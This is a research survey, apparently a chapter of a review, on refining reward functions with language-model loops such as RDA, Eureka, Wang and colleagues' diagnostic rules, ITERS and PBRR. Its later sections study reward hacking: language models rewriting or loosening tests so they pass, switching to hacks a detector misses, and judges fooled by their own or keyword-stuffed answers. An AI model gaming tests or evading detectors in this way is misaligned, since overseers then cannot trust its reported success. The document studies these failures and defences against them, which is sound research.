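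Their own system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), connects the video to particular reward components. GPT-5 divides the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward with one component for each. After the agent is trained, GPT-5 uses videos of the agent and the log of each component to score every subtask from 0 to 1, and it explains each score. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score, and GPT-5 uses the explanations to revise the wording of the subtasks and then the reward code.

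In one round, the humanoid learned to push the package by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 gave the subtask "Place both hands on the rear face of the box" a score of 0.5, citing the video and hand-contact rewards of only 0.14 and 0.25 at two points in the log. It concluded that the reward for moving the box forward was overwhelming the reward for contact. The revised code multiplies both rewards by

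min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

GPT-5's repair added a condition to two existing terms, so the humanoid earns nothing for moving the box if only one hand touches it. Deleting terms one at a time would not have suggested this repair, since both terms were useful.

Lee and colleagues measured success and alignment, meaning how closely the behaviour followed the instruction. GPT-4.1 rated alignment from videos. On 12 tabletop tasks, RDA scored slightly higher than Eureka on both alignment (0.95 against 0.87) and success (0.90 against 0.87). On four humanoid tasks, its alignment was much higher (0.70 against 0.47), but its success rate was slightly lower. The comparison favours RDA because it chose its rewards using a similar video rating. In the published version, Lee and colleagues say that their main claim concerns alignment, not raw success.

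RDA's parts were also added to Eureka one at a time, on the package task and on a task of plugging in a charger. The last row of the table comes from a separate test of how many candidates RDA needs.

| System | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Eureka, starting each round from the best earlier agent | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| The same, with analysis of videos | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| The same, with subtasks (the full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |
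| Full RDA with one candidate per round | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Most of the improvement in alignment came from the videos. Dividing the task into subtasks, the step that ties the diagnosis to particular reward terms, added only 0.02 to alignment, though it raised the success rate from 0.83 to 1. RDA seems to depend heavily on trying several revisions. With the same diagnostic information but only one candidate per round (final row), it succeeded less often than Eureka. These are averages over three seeds, so the smaller differences may be noise.

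RDA also struggles when an earlier subtask's reward conflicts with a later subtask. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball consistently discouraged the humanoid from learning to throw it. The video would show the humanoid holding the ball and never throwing it, which looks like a problem with the throwing reward.

### Three rules for diagnosing a probe run

Eureka and RDA train many agents in every round. *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, by Wang and colleagues, tests a loop that uses much less compute and calls the language model at most four times. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a reward, and an agent trains on it for a probe run of 500 episodes. If the agent succeeds in at least 95% of episodes, the loop stops. Otherwise, Haiku revises the reward, up to three times, and a new agent then trains on the final version for 3,000 episodes. Most of the tasks come from MiniGrid. In one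 of them, DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal.

After each probe run, the loop applies three rules:

| Diagnosis | Average reward per episode | Success rate | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Above 0.5 | Below 20% | None |
| Shaping too weak | Below 0.1 | Below 10% | None |
| Plateau | Any | Between 10% and 70% | More than 1,000 episodes, with success improving by less than 5 points |

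The first rule would catch both the circling agent and the DoorKey agent from the first section, which circled to collect a bonus that Haiku had given for every forward step and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. At 0.02 per step, an agent needs 26 forward steps in an episode to pass the reward threshold. Wang and colleagues call this fault "reward flooding", and it was one of two that recurred in Haiku's first attempts. The other was misunderstanding the environment, for example by treating the action number for "turn left" as a direction of travel.

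The rules use only the total reward and the success rate, so they can't identify which reward term caused the failure. Haiku has to find that term by reading the code. The prompt helps by including a fixed list of common mistakes, starting with an instruction not to add per-step bonuses.

Wang and colleagues print one DoorKey example in full. The first reward function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step on which the agent held the key with the door still shut. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting one more step to open the door reduces the value of the door bonus by 0.0025 but adds 0.01 for holding the key. An agent that hasn't yet discovered the goal therefore gets more reward by keeping the key and leaving the door shut. Haiku removed the holding bonus in its first revision. The success rate in probe runs rose from 29% to 67% and then to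 78%, and the final agent reached 99%.

None of the three rules can have contributed to this repair, because the success rates were too high for the first two and the probe runs were too short for the third. The code, the two averages and the fixed list were apparently enough for Haiku. The example also doesn't show that the holding bonus caused the poor performance, because by the end Haiku had also raised the door bonus to 0.3, removed a penalty for being slow and added one for standing still. To find out which changes mattered, someone would have to undo them one at a time and retrain.

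### What produced the gains

The full loop did very well on two of the nine grid tasks. The table shows success rates on these two tasks, averaged over ten seeds, for the full loop and several simpler alternatives.

| Method | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Haiku's first reward | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Haiku's first reward, with 4,500 training episodes | 57.9% | 54.8% |
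| Best of three independent rewards | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revision using only the success rate and average reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revision using those and the fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revision using those, the list and the three rules | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Reward written by a person | 100% | 29.2% |

In other environments, the gains were small or absent. On LavaGap, where the agent must avoid lava, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without shaping and 54.4% with the revised rewards.

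On KeyCorridor, asking for a revision without explaining common mistakes helped little and left the agent 75 points below the full loop. Adding a fixed list of these mistakes recovered 59 of those points, and adding the three rules recovered the other 16. The rules also added 10 points on DoorKey, but neither gain from the rules was statistically clear. A single seed accounts for 9.9 of the 10 points on DoorKey. On that seed, the agent reached 100% with the rules and 1% without them. The rules may have helped in a hard case, or the second reward may have been worse by chance.

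Wang and colleagues also removed each rule in turn, using three new seeds for each version:

| Version of the loop | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| All three rules | 93% | 71% |
| Without the reward-hacking rule | 95% | 100% |
| Without the weak-shaping rule | 64% | 100% |
| Without the plateau rule | 97% | 18% |

They interpret the improvement from 71% to 100% as a sign that the reward-hacking rule gave false alarms on KeyCorridor, leading Haiku to damage working rewards. This is plausible, since an agent may collect many useful intermediate rewards before it first reaches the goal. But the experiment was noisy. In the bottom row, removing the plateau rule changed nothing, because the rule never applied in runs of 500 episodes, yet the success rate on KeyCorridor was 53 points lower. The 29-point rise could easily be chance as well.

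More information didn't always help the rewriter. The reward code could normally read short descriptions of events, such as the agent opening a door. When Wang and colleagues removed these descriptions from both the prompt and the environment, success on KeyCorridor rose from 55.2% to 86.8% across five seeds. They suggest that the descriptions led Haiku to write overly specific rewards, although chance could again explain much of the difference.

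The strictest test gave the first attempt the same advice as the revisions, with complete documentation of the environment. Each pair of runs started from the same reward and seed, and Wang and colleagues tried three language models:

| Model | Task | First reward | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
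| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences is statistically significant after correction for testing six at once, but this doesn't mean that revision had no effect. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four of the ten seeds improved and the other six stayed the same. The test compares this result with what would happen if the direction of each change were random. With only four changes, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁴ = 0.125, so the result could not be significant even though every change was an improvement. The experiment was too small to detect an improvement when the first rewards were already this good.

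Wang and colleagues then compared the diagnostic loop with a simple search that used the same number of model calls and training episodes. Haiku wrote two rewards, the search kept the better one, and Haiku revised it twice without a diagnosis. The search averaged 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, while the loop averaged 94.6% and 46.5%. Neither difference is clear, but the results give no reason to prefer the diagnostic loop.

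### When the reward isn't the problem

A loop that rewrites the reward can help only if the reward is what limits the agent. To check this, Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five rewards and five seeds. On DoorKey, they attributed 96% of the variation in success to which reward Haiku wrote and almost none to the seed. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the reward accounted for only 7%. The uncertainty is large, especially for Hopper, but later results agree with these estimates. With the same total number of episodes, a Hopper agent trained for longer on its standard reward reached a return of 882, compared with 525 for an agent trained on revised rewards.

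The rules themselves also failed on Hopper and on HalfCheetah, the running robot. These tasks have no definition of success, so the software recorded a success rate of zero. Average rewards were around 2,000, far above the threshold of 0.5. The loop therefore reported reward hacking after every probe run, and Haiku kept removing useful terms.

For these tasks, Wang and colleagues replaced the three rules with a comparison between the two halves of the probe run. Returns now count as declining if the second half's average is less than 0.9 times the first half's, and as stagnant if the two averages differ by less than 5%. This stopped the false alarms but produced no reliable improvement. On HalfCheetah, the average return was 2,215 with the revised rewards and 2,190 with Haiku's first attempts.

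### Fault localization for coding agents

*From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested on a much larger scale whether locating a software fault helps a language model repair it. The researchers gave coding agents the results of six recent fault localization methods, all based on language models. The bugs came from 500 reported issues in Python projects and 854 failing tests in Java programs. The researchers used three methods on each collection, with three models making the repairs, and compared each of the 18 combinations with agents that had no such help.

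The agents fixed a smaller share of bugs on the first attempt in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The changes ranged from a loss of 4.45 percentage points to a gain of 0.40, and more accurate localization methods didn't consistently lead to better repairs. The agents could already search the code themselves and often found the relevant parts even when every suggested location was wrong.

Localization helped the agents reach relevant code sooner. When Shi and colleagues supplied accurate locations, the agents used up to 39.2% fewer tokens on the repair, although running a real localization method often used more tokens than it saved. Locations could help more when the bug report gave few clues about where to look. Describing the cause of the bug improved repairs more than giving the location alone.

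A reward function is much shorter than a software project, so a language model can read all of it and needs even less help finding the faulty line. But a coding agent can often test a guess in seconds, while a reward rewriter has to wait for a training run. Complaints about an agent's behaviour also rarely mention a reward term. Accurate diagnosis would therefore probably save more effort in reward repair than in software repair, even if it didn't raise the eventual success rate.

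Describing the cause probably helps here too. For the circling agent, "the step bonus is at fault" is less useful than "circling is worth 2.00 and the direct route 1.09", because the second also shows how far the bonus has to fall. Eureka, RDA and the diagnostic loop don't send the rewriter such a comparison.

### Learning a penalty from marked behaviour

People can often recognize bad behaviour without knowing which part of the reward caused it. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) introduced ITERS, a method that uses this kind of judgment. At intervals during training, the user watches the ten episodes that score highest under the current reward and marks any stretch of unwanted behaviour. The user can also explain the mark by choosing an important state feature or the important actions, or by writing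 a rule such as "more than five orders in a week".

ITERS uses the explanation to generate 10,000 variations of each marked stretch. These keep whatever the user said was important and randomize the rest. A neural network then learns to predict how often the user has marked behaviour like this, and its prediction becomes a penalty in the next round of training:

reward = original reward + λ × learned penalty for the last few steps

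The number λ sets how strongly the feedback counts. If the user marks the same behaviour again in a later round, the penalty grows.

Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three rewards that each lacked a necessary penalty. In a small grid world, the agent received 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step forward, but turning had no penalty, so it turned on the spot forever. The other tasks were driving on a highway with no penalty for changing lanes, and managing a shop's stock with no delivery cost. With the best values of λ, the agents learned to behave much like those trained on the correct rewards. This took an average of 3 marks in the grid world, 4.34 in the shop and 123.33 on the highway, where unwanted lane changes can happen in many more ways.

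ITERS can therefore repair omissions, but it only adds to the reward and does not check whether the existing terms are at fault. In the grid world, deleting the penalty for moving forward would also have stopped the agent from spinning and left a simpler reward.

The users in these experiments were programs that marked exactly the behaviour Gajcin and colleagues had in mind and always gave the correct explanation. Real people would make mistakes, and a mistaken explanation could do a lot of damage because ITERS would copy it into thousands of training examples. The value of λ also mattered. In the grid world, 0.1 worked better than 0.05 or 0.2, and Gajcin and colleagues had to find it by trial and error.

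### Correcting the reward for particular transitions

Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) asks people for less. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, have them compare pairs of episodes and say which is better. In each pair, one episode comes from an agent trained on the current reward, and the other from a reference policy, such as an older controller. PBRR then learns a correction g and adds it to the original proxy reward:

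new reward(s, a, s′) = proxy reward(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

The correction applies to individual transitions between states, so it locates the fault in particular actions and states but doesn't identify a term in the code. After each round, PBRR trains a new agent on the corrected reward, collects more comparisons and relearns g from all the comparisons.

Many different corrections could explain the same preferences. If people prefer episode A to episode B but the proxy ranks B higher, PBRR could raise the reward for A or lower it for B. It favours lowering B, on the assumption that reward hacking usually results from rewarding something too generously. To do this, it minimizes a loss with three parts:

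loss = L + λ₁ × [average of g(A)² + g(B)² where the proxy ranks the pair correctly] + λ₂ × [average of g(preferred episode)² where it doesn't]

L is the standard loss for learning from preferences, which is small when the corrected reward agrees with people's choices. The second part discourages changes where the proxy was already right. The third discourages changes to the better episode's reward where the proxy was wrong, so the least penalised way to fit the preference is to lower the worse episode's reward. The second and third parts weaken as the proxy agrees with more of the comparisons, so PBRR can eventually raise rewards if necessary.

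In a grid world with tomatoes, the agent should water all of them, but standing at a sprinkler makes them look watered and earns the proxy reward. The reference policy waters only a few. Without the two extra parts of the loss, PBRR's correction fitted the preferences but changed the wrong part of the reward. It learned to give high rewards for the tomatoes that the reference policy visited, so new agents went to those and ignored the others.

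### What the method guarantees

PBRR can also stop too early. Suppose an agent can choose one of four destinations, which the proxy ranks W, X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the reference policy always goes to Y. The first agent goes to W. People prefer Y to W, so PBRR lowers the reward for W, and the next agent goes to X. If X is the best destination, one round of comparisons has repaired the reward. But if Z is the best and X is second, people prefer X to Y and the proxy already ranks X above Y, so PBRR makes no further changes and no agent ever tries Z.

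Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that a version with extra exploration avoids getting stuck like this. Its total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The proof requires the true return to be a weighted sum of known features. It doesn't apply to the version in their main experiments, which omits the extra exploration because computing it is intractable for complex rewards.

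For that simpler version, they prove that if a round of repair leaves the agent's policy unchanged, then

J(π) ≥ J(π_ref)

where J is again the value under the true reward and π_ref is the reference policy. In other words, the repaired agent is at least as good as the reference. The proof assumes that training finds the best policy, that people compare every relevant pair of episodes without error, and that the corrected reward agrees with every comparison. It also assumes that people judge an episode by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. The simulated preferences in the experiments were noisy and depended on total reward, so they didn't meet these assumptions. And if the reference policy is poor, the guarantee promises little.

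### Results and limits

The experimental results are stronger than the guarantees. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on the tomato grid and on simulations of motorway traffic, insulin treatment and pandemic lockdowns, all with proxies known to cause reward hacking. The traffic proxy rewards high average speed, so the automated cars learn to block a slip road and keep other vehicles off the motorway. With nine seeds per method, in every environment except traffic, PBRR significantly outperformed every rival preference-learning method at some point during the repair. No rival method significantly outperformed PBRR after the first round of comparisons.

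One competing method learned a reward from preferences alone, without a proxy reward. After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato grid, it rewarded the agent for every entry into a square with a tomato, so the agent kept returning to the same square. The circling agent had the same problem, but here no one had written a faulty bonus. The preferences had favoured episodes that visited more tomatoes, and the network had failed to learn that only the first visit to each tomato counts.

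PBRR still needs a lot of feedback. Each round used 361 comparisons in the tomato grid and traffic simulations, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for lockdowns, and all came from a program that knew the true reward. PBRR also needs a reasonably informative proxy. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the tomato proxy with a random neural network, the repair failed. In the insulin simulation, agents that trained on the repaired reward for much longer than usual eventually got worse, which suggests that the reward still had faults they could exploit.

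A designer who wants to edit the original code could translate the correction back into reward terms by looking for the weight changes that best reproduce it:

g ≈ δ₁r₁ + δ₂r₂ + … + δₙrₙ

Each δ is a suggested change to one term's weight. For the circling agent, a correction of about −0.015 on every ordinary move and none at the goal would mean cutting the step bonus from 0.02 to 0.005. If no combination of weight changes came close to g, the reward would probably need a new term or condition. Either result would be tentative, because people judge whole episodes, and their preferences don't determine how to divide the correction among an episode's transitions. Retraining on the edited reward would show whether the edit had worked.

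## How a repair loop can settle on a fix that games its own test

A refinement loop tests each new reward, using for example a success rate, a warning rule or a language model's assessment of a video. A gamed fix is an edit to the reward that passes this test, or stops the warning from triggering, while the unwanted behaviour continues. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a loop that tries many edits keeps any that pass, whether or not they fix the behaviour.

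The diagnostic loop of Wang and colleagues is a convenient example because its thresholds are published. When few episodes succeed, the hacking rule fires if the average reward is above 0.5, and the weak-shaping rule fires if it is below 0.1. In a constructed case, an agent circles in DoorKey, averages a reward of 4.0 per episode and succeeds 5% of the time. The hacking rule correctly fires, and the language model responds by multiplying the whole reward function by 0.1.

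| Reward function | Average reward | Success rate | Hacking rule | Weak-shaping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 5% | Fires | Silent |
| Multiplied by 0.1 | 0.4 | 5% | Silent | Silent |

Scaling the reward doesn't change the best policy, so the agent has as much reason to circle as before. Any multiplier from 0.025 to 0.125 would stop both rules from triggering, and the probe runs are too short for the plateau rule to apply.

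Only the success rate still shows the failure. This loop checks that too, so it would keep revising the reward. But the language model would have no diagnosis to work from, and after the last revision the loop trains its final agent on whatever reward it has. A loop that stopped as soon as no rule fired would accept the scaled reward immediately.

Moving the threshold doesn't obviously help. When Wang and colleagues lowered it from 0.5 to 0.3, average success fell from 94% to 80% on DoorKey and rose from 53% to 74% on KeyCorridor. With at most five seeds per setting, these differences may be noise. Comparing two behaviours under the same reward seems better. If circling earns 4.0 and a successful episode earns 1.5, dividing the reward by ten changes these to 0.4 and 0.15, and circling still earns more.

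### Choosing the best of many candidates

Each Eureka search picks the reward with the highest fitness score from 80 candidates. A larger search is more likely to include a reward that scores well for the wrong reason. Suppose 2% of candidates produce an agent that exploits a gap in the fitness score. If the candidates are independent, the chance of getting at least one such reward is 6% with three candidates and 80% with 80 candidates. If the exploit also scores higher than the intended behaviour, the search will select that reward and base the next round on it.

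Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025) argue in *REvolve* that anyone who could write a good fitness score could probably write a good reward just as easily, so their method uses human judgment instead. In each of seven generations, GPT-4 writes 16 rewards, and ten people each watch 20 pairs of short videos and choose the better agent in each pair. An Elo system, like the one that ranks chess players, turns their choices into scores. The judges also mark what was good or bad about the behaviour, and GPT-4 uses this feedback when it revises a reward.

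Hazra and colleagues also ran a version that used a hand-written fitness score and automatic feedback. Judges who had taken no part in the search preferred the agents from the human-guided version on all three tasks: driving, humanoid running, and opening a door with a robot hand. The human-guided agents led by 46 to 72 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 57% to 60% of comparisons.

This isn't good evidence of gaming, because the agents selected by the hand-written score also did worse on that score, when exploiting it should have made them do better. The judges' comments may simply have given GPT-4 more useful information. The results also come from only two seeds.

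A later test in the same paper gives a clearer reason to distrust the driving score. Hazra and colleagues trained new agents on the best reward in a simulation with heavier traffic. The agents lasted an average of 135 steps out of 1,000, while a human driver lasted all 1,000. Yet the hand-written score was 0.68 for the agents and 0.75 for the human. A gap that small would do little to steer a search toward drivers who finish the route.

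Fitness scores for robots often leave out how the robot moves. The humanoid's score rewards staying upright and running fast, so a violent, jerky gait could score as well as a smooth one. If a repair loop scores a robot arm only on whether an object reaches its target, it may select a reward that makes the arm slam into things. A language model that writes rewards from a text description can easily omit force limits that the description doesn't mention. A penalty for abrupt movement might fix this, but one that is too large could stop the arm from grasping anything, since grasping requires contact and small corrections. Combining success and smoothness into one score would hide such trade-offs, so the designer should look at the two measures separately.

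Search over programs has the same problem. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, uses a language model to rewrite code repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well. According to Google Cloud's user guide *Reward hacking prevention*, a search that maximizes a weighted sum of sub-scores may concentrate on one and ignore the others. The guide suggests lowering that sub-score's weight, which may take two or three trial runs to get right.

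### Penalizing only what a detector sees

A repair loop can add a penalty for the bad behaviour whenever a detector finds it, instead of changing the existing reward terms. In two studies of the same environment, the results depended heavily on the information available to the detector.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave language models an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one for the answer and one containing the test. The model could edit both files and earned a reward if the test passed, so it could get the reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the test or the problem. The researchers separately checked whether the answer solved the original puzzle, and counted a response as hacking if it passed the test but did not solve the puzzle.

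The penalty reduces the reward for a hacked response from 1 to 1 − p, where p is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. In this environment, a wrong answer can pass only if the model has changed a file, so comparing the files before and after catches every hack. Without the penalty, a Qwen2.5-7B model ended up hacking over 96% of the time. With it, hacking fell below 20% during training, and the model kept getting better at the puzzle.

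Hacking still pays under this penalty if the model rarely solves the puzzle. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability q earns q on average, so hacking earns more whenever

1 − p > q

Honesty earns more reward than hacking only if the model solves more than 75% of puzzles when p = 0.25, or more than 25% when p = 0.75. As expected, larger penalties suppressed hacking more.

The benefit carried over to ordinary programming problems. As the penalty increased, hacks fell from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests on the HumanEval benchmark, and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems. The HumanEval rate was 3% before any of this training. Most of the hacks on these benchmarks involved copying expected answers from the visible tests, a behaviour the penalty had never targeted.

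Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used the same puzzle with a detector deliberately built to catch only one kind of hack. It caught every response that replaced the test with one that always passes. The Qwen3-8B model they started with hacked 4.7% of the time. After training with a penalty, it never used the detectable hack, but in about 26% of responses it loosened the test in a way the detector missed. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

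A total of 26% isn't very different from Khalifa and colleagues' "below 20%", but Khalifa and colleagues' detector could still detect the remaining hacks, so a developer would know about them and could raise the penalty. Ward and colleagues' detector would indicate that the problem was solved. Ward and colleagues also estimated which model a developer would choose by scoring each one on its training reward minus twice its detected hacking rate. Excluding their own method, the model that scored highest was a penalized one that hacked 28% of the time.

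Ward and colleagues' tests on other programming problems support the explanation that coverage matters. In these versions, the model could edit the tests.

| Problems | Type of hack | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | The type the detector catches | 26.3% | 0.5% |
| HumanEval | All other types | 2.9% | 6.9% |
| LeetCode | The type the detector catches | 19.2% | 0.4% |
| LeetCode | All other types | 43.7% | 38.9% |

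Ward and colleagues' penalty almost eliminated the type of hack it targeted, even in new environments, but had little effect on other types. Khalifa and colleagues' penalty covered every hack in training and also reduced a different type outside training. Perhaps a model is less likely to learn a general habit of hacking if training penalizes every form of it. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models and measured hacking differently, and Ward and colleagues trained only three penalized models.

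Ward and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on six toy tasks. In one, the model answers simple questions and earns a bonus for using any of four emphatic words, one of which the detector ignores. When training included a penalty for words the detector caught, the model settled on the ignored word. They chose tasks and detectors for which penalties fail in this way, so their results don't show how often this happens in practice.

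A developer can measure a detector's recall, the share of hacks it catches, only on known hacks. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets each judge's threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate and then compares recall. This is a fair way to choose between judges, but it would still give Ward and colleagues' detector a perfect score if all the test examples were of the type it catches.

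### Replacing one exploit with another

A loop can also remove the exploited term and put an equally exploitable one in its place. Suppose the language model deletes the circling agent's step bonus and adds a bonus of 0.2 for picking up a key. If the agent can drop the key and pick it up again, it earns 0.2 every two moves, worth

0.2/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 10

in total, against 1 for the goal. The agent no longer circles, so a failure test that looks only for circling will pass. The bonus needs a condition that limits it to once per episode. Wang and colleagues make this possible by giving the reward code a memory that lasts for one episode. They point out that even a one-time bonus can change which behaviour is best, although the agent can't keep collecting it.

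An exploit can also go away and return in another form without any change to the reward. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. A response earned 0.5 if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed all the tests, and the models could rewrite the tests. Training went through three phases:

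1. For about the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because their new tests still contained checks that their own solutions failed.
2. Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. They then went back to rewriting the tests, now in a form that always passed, and this dominated the rest of the 200 steps.

The pattern appeared with all five seeds for both models. It could easily mislead a refinement loop. If the designer edited the reward at step 10 and ended the probe run at step 20, hacking would be declining and the edit would seem to have worked, although the same decline happens without it. Training another agent on the unedited reward for the same number of steps would reveal the mistake.

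Wu and Tang think that the models return to hacking because honest solutions earn too little reward. To test this, they limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update. The lower the limit, the sooner hacking returned. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama still went back to hacking. So a repair may last longer if it also makes the intended behaviour easier to learn, for example by starting with easier tasks.

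They also compared several ways to suppress the hacking. One was to ask a language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, in general terms whether a response exploited the evaluator, and to apply a penalty based on its answer. Their own method, Advantage Modification, gives less credit to responses when the model's internal activations resemble those for taking a shortcut.

| Training | Phi-4-mini hacking rate | Llama-3.2-3B hacking rate |
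|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Advantage Modification (better version) | 24.9% | 15.1% |
| No access to the tests during training | 2.5% | 1.9% |

All the models, including those in the last row, could edit the tests during this evaluation. Removing access during training worked far better than either penalty. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting permissions is generally simpler, and say they left the tests editable to study hacking. A designer who can close a loophole in the environment should do that before trying to penalize its use.

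### When a language model grades its own revisions

In some loops, the same model revises the work and judges whether the revision is an improvement. In the Reward Design Agent, for example, GPT-5 does both. If it misunderstands the task, it may write a reward for the wrong behaviour and then give that behaviour a high score.

A repair loop can settle on a fix that games its own test without any training of the language model. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studies a loop in which a generator writes an essay, an evaluator scores it and gives feedback, and the generator revises it. People score the essays by the same criteria, and the paper defines reward hacking as a significant divergence between their scores and the evaluator's. According to *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a guide to designing such loops, this divergence arises spontaneously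 when the generator and evaluator share context. The guide recommends separating the two and, where possible, basing the check on something outside the model.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that revised another model's prompt. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords in the explanations it read, so the optimizer rewrote the prompt to make every explanation begin with standard text full of those words. Scores rose, although the new text added nothing. A reward loop could do the same if its judge read a written summary of the agent's behaviour instead of observing the behaviour directly.

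The strongest quantitative evidence comes from training a model directly on its own verdicts, which applies more pressure than a few revisions would. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models this way on school mathematics problems, with no answer key and the models' reasoning suppressed. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%.

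Zhou gives a simple limit on how bad this can get. The acceptance rate can't exceed 100%, so

acceptance rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

At 20% accuracy, the gap can be at most 80 percentage points, and here it reached 74. At 95% accuracy, it could be at most 5. Self-grading is therefore most dangerous on tasks the model usually fails, which are also where designers are most likely to want a refinement loop.

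Using a different model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. Zhou found that the wrong answers also fooled judges from the Llama and Gemma families. Even when judges from three families all had to agree, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. A "de-anchored" reward, designed so that a plausible answer can't sway the judge, kept the rate of wrongly accepted answers at zero throughout training. A reward loop might copy this by having the judge describe what the agent does in a video before telling it the task or how the reward changed.

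### Checks from outside the loop

A held-out test is one whose results the rewriter never receives. Khalifa and colleagues, for example, kept the true reward out of training and used it only for evaluation. Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve users to keep the scoring code in a file that the language model can't see, and to check the winning program on held-out data.

LLM judges also need to be tested on held-out data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes developers who adjusted their judge's prompt on a subset of 15 directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 code repositories, the same prompt agreed with human labels 51.9% of the time.

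A test stops being held out once its results influence the next revision. If the designer runs it after every round and keeps the reward with the best result, the test has become another fitness score. A held-out test also has to measure something that the loop's own test doesn't. New puzzles wouldn't have exposed the hacking in Ward and colleagues' penalized model if the same detector had checked the answers. A held-out success rate would be enough for the scaled reward, but if a robot succeeds by moving dangerously, the designer would need to measure its movements or watch it.

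Failing a held-out test doesn't prove that the agent is gaming anything. Khalifa and colleagues note that a program may pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because of an ordinary bug, so the designer still has to look at some of the failures.

Retraining from scratch removes habits that an agent learned under an earlier reward, so its behaviour depends only on the new one. It also allows a longer run, which matters if the exploit appears late. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, final success on KeyCorridor averaged 40% when the loop's probe runs lasted 500 episodes and 100% when they lasted 800. Each setting had only three seeds, but longer probe runs should at least give the loop more reliable information.

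Testing with several seeds helps when a fix works only some of the time. If agents trained on the revised reward still misbehave in 30% of runs, a single run has a 70% chance of looking clean. The chance that all runs look clean falls to 17% with five runs and 3% with ten. The number of seeds needed varies between tasks. The seed hardly mattered on DoorKey, but on KeyCorridor, Wang and colleagues attributed about half the variation to neither the reward nor the seed alone. That half could include rewards that work with some seeds and fail with others.

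More seeds can't correct a systematic error in the test, though. An agent trained on the scaled reward would fail to trigger the alarm with every seed, and a judge biased toward certain keywords would still favor them.

### Using a detector without rewarding evasion

Ward and colleagues' own method, GRAFT, uses the detector without letting it change the reward. It is a form of gradient routing, which controls which parts of a network learn from which examples. GRAFT adds two small groups of neurons to each layer, called "retain" and "forget", and trains only those. If g is the update that a set of responses would normally cause, the two groups receive

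retain: g(unflagged responses)

forget: g(unflagged responses) + 2 × g(flagged responses)

The doubling keeps the total learning from flagged responses about the same as usual. After training, the developer deletes the forget group, which should contain most of what the model learned about hacking. The model also trains on a separate task with only the retain group active, so it still works after the deletion.

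A penalty makes undetected hacks earn more reward than detected ones. With GRAFT, both earn the full reward, so the model gains nothing by switching to hacks that the detector misses. In the puzzle environment, it learned the detectable hack and didn't explore the others much. Before the deletion, it hacked in up to 38% of responses. Afterwards, it hacked in 1.6%, below the 4.7% it started with, and its success rate on a version that can't be hacked had risen from 60% to 79%. When the researchers updated both groups on every response, the model still hacked about 22% of the time after the deletion, so most of the reduction came from the routing.

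Ward and colleagues chose the detectors' blind spots themselves and didn't test language-model judges in their reinforcement learning experiments. When they swapped the detectable and undetectable hacks in one toy task, the GRAFT model hacked about 60% of the time. They suggest that GRAFT depends on the detector catching a substantial share of the hacks. GRAFT also often did worse on the intended task than a penalty did. A model that hacks in every response can't learn the intended behaviour because it never produces it.

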